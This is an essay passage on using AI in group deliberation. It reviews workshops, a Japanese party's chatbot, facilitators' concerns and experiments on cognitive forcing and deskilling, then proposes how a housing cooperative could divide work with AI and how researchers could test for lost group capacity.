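The designers of the Digital Democracy Lab wanted AI to slow people down. The lab, part of an EU-funded research project called KT4D (Knowledge Technologies for Democracy), held four workshops in late 2024, in Brussels, Madrid, Kraków and Dublin, on how the EU should help workers as AI changes the labour market. *From Efficiency to Deliberation* (Ohren, Calderón Lüning et al., 2026) describes the lab's interruptions, which were meant to make people stop and think, as "meaningful frictions".

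The main obstacle was that participants could not question the chatbot alone. The group had to agree on the wording of each question before a facilitator typed it in, and the answer appeared on a shared screen. Participants could also inspect and select the chatbot's 30 sources. A quiz at the start gave each person one of eight labels, such as "technology skeptic" or "worker advocate", and the chatbot adjusted its answers accordingly. Commercial systems usually hide such profiling. The designers made the chatbot write in a flat, bureaucratic style because they hoped people would criticise it.

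Ohren and colleagues report that agreeing on a question led people to discuss what they really wanted to know before they turned to solutions. Many participants complained that the labels were crude and divisive. Participants in Kraków distrusted government sources, and those in Madrid were wary of news media. People in both cities also asked about local problems that the chatbot couldn't help with.

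These findings come from field notes and from hour-long conversations with the facilitators afterwards. There was no comparison group using an ordinary chatbot, and nobody tested whether participants reasoned better at the end. The groups were also unusual: about 30 people in Brussels, half of them from policymaking bodies; 16 economics students in Kraków; 12 people from technology and design in Dublin; and 12 people recruited through a charity in Madrid. They had no decision to make, so being slowed down did them little harm.

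The paper is also inconsistent about how people reacted. It concludes that participants met the obstacles with curiosity rather than frustration, but says elsewhere that some technical faults were "more frustrating than fruitful". Those faults were unplanned, so the obvious lesson is that friction needs a purpose. Ohren and colleagues also concede that whoever designs the obstacles has power over the discussion, and that the workshops depended heavily on skilled facilitators. An association without a skilled facilitator might find that the obstacles only made its meetings longer.

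However, other groups can easily copy the practice of agreeing on a question before asking the chatbot. If the heating committee did this, its three members would have to work out whether they wanted to know what a heat pump costs to buy or to run. They would also all see the same answer.

### A party that kept the choice

Team Mirai, a new Japanese party, used a chatbot before the lower house election in early 2026. Wichers reports that the chatbot handled more than 38,000 questions and gathered over 6,000 suggestions. Voters worried about rising prices, and other parties promised to cut the consumption tax. A sizeable minority doubted the tax cut, partly because the tax pays for social programmes. The party decided to represent those doubters and won 11 seats with almost 7 per cent of the vote, more than double its target.

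A new party can do well for many reasons, so the result doesn't show that the chatbot won votes. Users talked to the chatbot individually rather than deliberating with one another. The party then made a political choice that it could not have settled by counting suggestions. If it had simply followed the most common request, it might have backed the tax cut. Voters could see what Team Mirai had chosen and vote against it, so responsibility was clear.

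The limits on the chatbot's answers were less visible. After the party published parts of the code, readers could see a list of blocked terms that restricted its answers on some issues. Wichers couldn't establish whether the party knew about these restrictions. The party had also built the chatbot on Claude, whose limits Anthropic sets. A voter whose concern involved a blocked term might have got an unhelpful answer and given up, and the party would never have learned of the concern.

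### When software sorts the ideas

People who run assemblies have noticed a drawback of using AI that participation figures don't measure. At a May 2026 meeting of DemocracyNext's practitioner network, one facilitator called grouping ideas into themes "the heart of the process" and said that handing it to somebody else would make the result worse. Others described an "instant lacklustreness" when AI does this work, as if people sensed that their task had been taken away. Zakia Elvang of the Danish organisation We Do Democracy compared the effect to a "layer of plastic wrap" between participants and their results.

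There are reasons to discount this testimony. The speakers earn their living from work that AI might replace, and DemocracyNext quotes them in support of an argument it already favours. It doesn't say how many facilitators disagreed. The drop in energy could also have another cause. Sorting usually comes late in the day, and people who move cards around a wall may simply be livelier than people who read a page.

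Still, experienced facilitators have watched many groups do this with and without software, and they are trained to notice sudden changes of mood. Their reports also fit the evidence from the sewing factory that being heard matters more than the information exchanged. I trust the reports as a sign that something changes in the group, but not as evidence that people decide worse or learn less.

Esch shows how easily others can take over this step from members. Between sessions, the members' 91 guiding ideas became four clusters and then 30 "drafting ideas". Snakke & Co.'s job included synthesis, so its staff probably did most of the sorting. They also used Claude to help structure documents, and checked its output. Members got the relevant guiding ideas back when they started drafting, so they could have spotted a bad grouping.

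They could probably have done the sorting themselves. If each idea was 25 words long, reading all 91 would take about ten minutes. Reading Bowling Green's 3,940 ideas at the same length would take nearly seven hours, not counting the sorting. The practitioners' warning therefore applies much more strongly to a room of 40 people than to a county.

### Who could run the process again

vTaiwan's volunteers have shown that they can keep a consultation going without the government. The other projects relied more on outsiders. Warren County had InnoEngine, Jigsaw and a team of data designers, although Polis itself is open-source software that anyone can use. In Esch, DemocracyNext spent 18 months helping the city build its skills and design the assembly, Snakke & Co. ran the sessions, and a co-founder of Dembrane watched over the software during them. Another city could hire the same people, but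 that wouldn't make its residents any better at governing themselves.

Organisers can also learn a lot from a project while participants learn little. The published accounts give the numbers of votes, ideas and recommendations, and some describe how people felt. They don't report whether participants later chaired a meeting, handled a dispute or drafted a compromise without help. DemocracyNext, which cares more about these abilities than most, says researchers still have to develop ways to measure them. The University of Luxembourg is evaluating the Esch assembly independently of the team that ran it.

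Esch may also offer a practical test. Its assembly members asked the city to set up regular citizens' assemblies, with 24 in favour, four recording minor concerns and nobody objecting. If the city agrees, it could invite some of the first 40 members to facilitate tables at the next assembly and see how much outside help they need.

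## Deciding what to automate and testing for lost capacity

The cooperative has to replace its heating, probably before researchers work out how to measure what a group loses by using AI. Its members can still decide, item by item, what to hand to software, and they can keep a few counts to help them notice if they chose badly.

### When to save effort and when to spend it

Practice in deliberating is useful only if members will need the skill again. They would gain almost nothing from debating the date of the window cleaning, so software may as well pick it. The same goes for a one-off question that nobody feels strongly about, such as which firm should take away the old boiler. Members should also accept help when somebody couldn't take part without it. A member who can't follow the language, for example, gets no practice by sitting through the meeting.

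The effort is easier to justify when a decision recurs, divides the members and binds people who voted against it. Setting charges is such a decision, because the cooperative does it every year and the 10 opponents will have to pay whatever the other 30 decide.

Some decisions are both urgent and contested. If the boiler fails in January, members need heat that week, but they can decide later who pays for the next 20 years. An assistant could compare prices for temporary heaters, and members could approve the rental by message and discuss charges at a proper meeting.

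An assistant that runs by default treats every agenda item the same way. Rosani and colleagues advise teams to write AI into the agenda instead, for example as a 15-minute slot near the end in which it plays the sceptic. The chair then has to decide for each item whether the group wants help.

### Making people answer first

Several safeguards for group decisions rely on *cognitive forcing*, arranging a task so that people have to think before they accept a suggestion. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose (*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, 2026). With AI, the obvious version is to make people give their own answer before they see the AI's.

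In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in three quarters of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

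| Meals on which the AI was wrong | Found the right ingredient | Followed the AI's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – |
| Suggestion shown at once | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 48% |

Forcing helped on the meals the AI got wrong, but people still did much worse on them than people who had no AI. Across all the meals, forcing made no real difference to accuracy. The three kinds of forcing worked about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than a 30-second wait.

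People tended to resist the AI's mistakes best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Forcing raised the share who chose the best replacement on the misleading meals from 2 to 11 per cent among people who enjoy effortful thinking, and from 3 to 6 per cent among the rest, though the smaller rise could be chance. In the cooperative, the members who already like an argument might gain the most.

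Forcing doesn't always work, either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which AI recommendations biased judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three versions of forcing failed to reduce that bias. Forcing is probably worth a few minutes of a meeting, but it can't be the only safeguard.

### The heating decision, stage by stage

Here is one way to divide the work, with rough guesses at how many extra minutes each member would spend compared with accepting the software's output unchanged.

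| Stage | What to automate | What members keep | Extra minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records and translation | Transcripts, translation, draft minutes | Confirming each decision aloud before they leave | 5 |
| Summaries | A summary of all comments, with references | Writing their own account first, then comparing | 10 |
| Opinion map | Grouping votes, listing shared and divisive statements | Explaining the divisive ones to each other | 10 |
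| Drafts | Several versions of a plan | Arguing first, then choosing, combining or recording no agreement | 20 |
| Facilitation | Private prompts to the chair, fewer each time | Chairing in turn | 15 |

That adds up to an hour each, or 40 hours across the cooperative. If members write 300 words each, a summary saves about 47 minutes for anyone who would have read everything, so this plan takes slightly more time than the summary saves. Members would spend that time arguing instead of reading. A group that mainly wants shorter meetings should drop some of these steps. The opinion map is the easiest to drop, since 40 people can find out who objects by asking.

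**Records and translation.** Keeping records and translating are mostly access friction, and DemocracyNext is right that groups lose almost nothing by automating them. The exception is agreeing on what the group decided. If the chair reads out each decision and asks whether anybody disagrees, a member can dispute the wording while the others are still in the room. Some people may speak less freely on the record, so members should be able to pause the recording, as they could in Esch.

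**Summaries.** People seem to understand more when they assemble a summary than when they receive one. In *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), 30 students took notes on three short lectures. Software offered finished, structured notes every minute or two in one lecture, a brief summary about every 15 seconds in another, and a plain transcript in the third. Students could drag any of this into their own notes.

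On a test without notes, students averaged 13.9 points after using the brief summaries, 11.9 after the transcript and 10.3 after the finished notes. They also scored lowest with the finished notes when they could consult what they had written down. Students had edited 40 per cent of the brief summaries they used but only 8 per cent of the points they took from the finished notes. They still liked the finished notes best. The study was small, covered lectures and did not include unassisted note-taking for comparison, so it is only weak evidence about meetings.

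The cooperative could ask each member to read five neighbours' comments before anyone sees the AI's summary, with software assigning the comments so that each gets five readers. The reading takes about six minutes. Each member then writes three sentences on what people want and why, and compares them with the summary. If four members mention the neighbour who heats only one room and the summary doesn't, the group knows what to fix. Nobody seems to have tested this exact procedure.

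*Democracy's Compression Problem* (Noveck, Reboot Democracy, 2026) proposes five standards for AI that helps governments listen. Its output should be faithful to what people said, preserve disagreement, let readers trace claims to the evidence, let the people it represents contest it, and connect to a decision. In a group of 40, tracing is easy because each line of the summary can list the numbers of the comments it is based on. Anyone can then check in a minute whether six members said they couldn't afford the increase.

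References don't reveal omissions, however, so the software should also list every comment that no line cites. Dissent needs its own paragraph, and the dissenters should approve the wording.

**Opinion maps.** A chair who shows the map should put divisive statements next to shared ones, so that members see "Nobody on a low income should pay more" as well as "Spread any increase over three years" before they start bargaining. The order may also matter. In an experiment cited by Enríquez and colleagues, people felt better represented and thought the process fairer when they saw comments like their own before different ones.

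Showing members how they are split may make them settle into opposing camps. Asking for the reasons behind the votes, without asking voters to identify themselves, might reduce that risk. The chair should also wait to show the map until members have shared what they know, because groups that discover they agree tend to stop looking for facts.

**Drafts.** *Too Late to Prune* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to let AI start drafting slightly before people have finished arguing. The researchers asked 148 teams of three students in China to invent a product, with 15 minutes to search for ideas, 15 to choose and develop the best, and 10 to check the result. Experts' scores averaged 4.88 for teams that had AI only while searching, 4.52 for teams that had it only while choosing, and 4.39 for teams without it. The gap between the first two figures is about 0.6 standard deviations.

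Teams that had AI while searching for ideas had written down about 20 by the time they had to choose, and they discarded most of them. Teams without AI had four. Teams that first got AI at the choosing stage used 29 per cent of their requests to look for more ideas. They also put 10 per cent of the AI's output into their proposals without first sharing it in the team's chat, compared with 4 per cent for teams that had AI early. A hardship fund that appears in a draft at half past nine could likewise get into the plan without much scrutiny.

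But early help reduced the teams' own written ideas from 3.9 to 1.3. The task also differed from the cooperative's because no student would have to pay for the team's choice. And teams don't necessarily want AI early. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) reports that teams used it less for coming up with ideas and more for converging and deciding, though their choices don't show what worked best.

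The best time for the cooperative to ask the assistant for drafts is probably after members have given their reasons and written their own proposals, but before they start settling on terms. They could ask for three drafts that divide the cost differently and show them on a shared screen next to the members' own. The ballot should also include "No agreement yet", with a date for the next meeting and a statement of what happens until then. Choosing that option would be risky if the boiler is about to fail.

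Members should also agree on what to ask the AI for. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) had 297 people write policy and business briefs with AI. About half first had to specify their reader, their goal and a structure. Their briefs scored 0.29 standard deviations higher than the other participants' briefs, and still 0.21 higher on a second brief written without the planning prompts. An AI did most of the scoring, but human raters who read 107 of the briefs also preferred those from the planning group.

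Planning made the first brief take 28 minutes instead of 16, and people rated the AI as less helpful and more demanding. They still had the AI for the second brief, so the result shows that they had learned to direct it, not that they wrote better alone. In the cooperative, the instructions might include the largest increase anyone should face, and people would do much of the negotiating in agreeing on that figure.

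**Facilitation.** Members who want to learn to chair meetings can take turns, with software privately showing them who hasn't spoken or which objection nobody has answered. The software should then gradually stop prompting them. A new chair might get every prompt at her first meeting, only those she asks for at her third, and none by her fifth.

*From Scaffolding to Internalization* (2026), a small experiment on chest compressions, provides some evidence for fading. Trainees whose visual and physical guidance was gradually removed did slightly worse straight after training than trainees who kept it throughout, but better on a later test without guidance. Chairing is a very different skill, but a cooperative that judged its new chairs after two meetings could make the mistake of keeping the prompts.

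Software can also show people how much they rely on it. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) had 704 people practise fractions, most of them with an assistant that gave full answers only on request. Between problems, some saw feedback on how much help they had asked for and what that meant for their learning. This roughly halved their odds of asking for a full answer. Their odds of solving a later problem unaided were 1.5 times as high, though the range of uncertainty (0.98 to 2.33) just includes no effect. Awarding points for needing less help made people use the assistant less but didn't raise their later scores.

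People who received feedback did about as well on the test as those who had never had AI, so the feedback seems to have prevented a decline without producing an improvement. A chair could get similar feedback after each meeting on how many silent members she had noticed before the software did.

All these rules could become a burden. Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, studied 194 pairs of employees at the clothing retailer Gap. Half the pairs had to meet by video, talk through a plan and have AI draft it from the transcript, while the others worked however they liked. The pairs required to follow the procedure produced fewer documents, which an AI grader also scored lower.

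The two sets of pairs worked at different times of day, and many of those given the protocol couldn't connect to their partners. Of the 165 people whose behaviour the researchers classified, only 37 had followed the protocol as intended. The experiment is therefore good evidence that elaborate procedures break down, but it only weakly supports the claim that structure makes work worse. The cooperative should start with one or two of these steps, probably the members' own accounts and the separate paragraph for dissent.

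### Signs of decay that a group can count

Members' satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a tool is harming them. Students in Chen and colleagues' study preferred the notes they learned least from, and writers in Kewenig and colleagues' study gave lower ratings to the version that improved their work. Counts are more reliable, especially if the cooperative starts keeping them before it adopts an assistant.

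| What to count | How | Innocent reasons for a bad figure |
|---|---|---|
| Members who chaired a meeting without AI in the past year | Check the minutes | Few meetings, or an experienced chair moved away |
| Objections per proposal | Count distinct reasons against it in the transcript | Better proposals |
| Members who can state the minority's reasons | Ask eight of the majority to write them down, and let the minority mark them | A complicated dispute |
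| Share of an AI draft that members change | Compare the draft with the final text | Better drafts |
| What happens when the tool is down | Hold some meetings without it, and note whether members reach a decision or postpone it | A harder agenda |

Small counts vary from year to year. If the cooperative considers six proposals a year and hears three objections to each, it will count 18 objections. A fall to 12 the next year could easily be chance. A fall in several of the counts at once would be more worrying.

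The meetings without software are the most informative, provided that they include something members care about. If the treasurer proposes to put off the budget until the assistant is working again, the cooperative has found a dependence on the assistant that a survey would not have revealed. The number of members who have chaired a meeting unaided is the easiest result to act on. If only two people have done so all year, somebody else should run the next one.

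None of this can show that AI caused a decline, because the cooperative has no twin that carried on without it.

### The experiment nobody has run

To find out, researchers would need hundreds of groups whose members expect to go on meeting, such as tenants' associations or student societies. Each group would first make a decision without AI, to give a baseline. The researchers would then randomly assign each group to use AI throughout, to use AI that they phase out, or to use none. For six months, the groups would meet monthly to decide how to spend a small but real budget. Meetings should last equally long in all three conditions, since otherwise the groups with AI might spend less time together.

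Every group would then make decisions without AI, first after one week and again after three months. If a gap had closed by the second test, members had probably just needed to get used to working unaided, but a gap that remained would be a more serious loss. Comparing the AI groups with groups that never had AI, as well as with their own baseline, would also catch skills that people failed to gain.

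The tests should cover more than one ability. A hidden-profile task would show whether members can still pool what they know. Having a randomly chosen member chair a dispute over who pays would show whether an ordinary member can run a difficult discussion. Raters who don't know which groups had AI could score the recordings. Each member could also write down the other side's reasons, which the other side would then mark.

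Finally, the researchers could mix the members into new groups. If people who had used AI did as well as everyone else in the new groups but badly in their old one, the loss would be in the members' shared knowledge of their group, not in their individual skills.

The obstacle is the number of groups. A group produces one decision, so it counts as one observation however many people are in it. Suppose that the true loss is 0.3 standard deviations, written d = 0.3. That is a modest loss, about as large as the chatbot's benefit in Li and colleagues' experiment, but an association would want to know about it. The usual formula for the number of groups in each arm is

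n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 comes from accepting a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference (the test's "power"). With d = 0.3, this gives 2 × 7.84 / 0.09, or about 175 groups per arm. In groups of four, that is 700 people per arm and 2,100 across all three arms. If one group in five dropped out, the researchers would have to start with more than 2,600 people.

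Existing experiments on groups are mostly far smaller, so they could reliably detect only much larger effects.

| Groups in each arm | Smallest difference with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 12, as in Lee and colleagues' comparison of two AI designs | 1.2 |
| 30, as Huang and colleagues planned | 0.74 |
| 46, as in Córdova and colleagues' experiment | 0.6 |
| 175 | 0.3 |

Recruiting this many people is possible, since Li and colleagues brought together 391 groups for a single session, but keeping them for most of a year is much harder. Nine one-hour meetings for 2,100 people come to 18,900 hours, which at £15 an hour would cost about £280,000, excluding software, staff and raters. The AI would also be out of date by the time the results came out. These problems help explain why nobody has the answer.

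If groups' baseline scores had a correlation of 0.6 with their final scores, adjusting for the baseline would reduce the number of groups needed to about 112 per arm.

They could also measure individuals instead of groups, although four members of one group provide less information than four unconnected people because group members tend to resemble each other. Farach and colleagues found a correlation of 0.14 between partners' scores on individual work. With that correlation, about 63 groups of four per arm would be enough to detect a loss of 0.3 in members' own skills. Members who had met for months would probably be more alike, and a correlation of 0.5 would raise the number of groups per arm to 110. Either way, it takes fewer groups to find out whether members have lost skills than whether the group has, which is one reason there is so much more evidence about individuals.

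Finding no difference would also be useful. With 175 groups per arm, the margin of error would be about 0.2 standard deviations, so the result would rule out a much larger loss, at least for the groups, tasks and software in the study.
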